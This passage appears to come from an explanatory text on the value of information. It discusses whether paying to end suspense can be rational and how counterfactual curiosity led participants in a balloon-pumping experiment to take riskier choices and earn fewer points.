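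Paying to end suspense is not necessarily a mistake. The value formula counts only payoffs that depend on the state and the action, but a person may also care about the waiting itself. Suppose the manager would pay 10 for each bit of uncertainty removed. At a prior of 0.9, the balanced test has no value for the launch decision, but it removes 0.105 bits on average, so the manager should be willing to pay about 1 for it. Adding this preference changes the payoffs but not the rest of the theory. However, assuming a taste for information can justify any purchase of it, unless the taste is measured separately and stays stable, as it did in Bennett and colleagues' experiment.

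This defense is harder to make for the players in Rischall and colleagues' instrumental tasks. They were not making a mistake if they enjoyed seeing large prizes enough to give up nearly half of their expected points, but the small stakes make it difficult to tell how much they would have paid for this pleasure.

Curiosity can also lead to worse decisions later. In *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity*, participants pumped up a balloon for points, and some paid to see what they had missed by stopping when they did. They pumped 4.97 times on average, when six or seven would have been best, so taking slightly more risk would have helped. But across five experiments, those who took much more risk after looking earned far fewer points in the next round. Useless information can cause a Bayesian to lose only the price paid for it, but someone who overreacts to what they missed can end up worse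 off even when the information is free.
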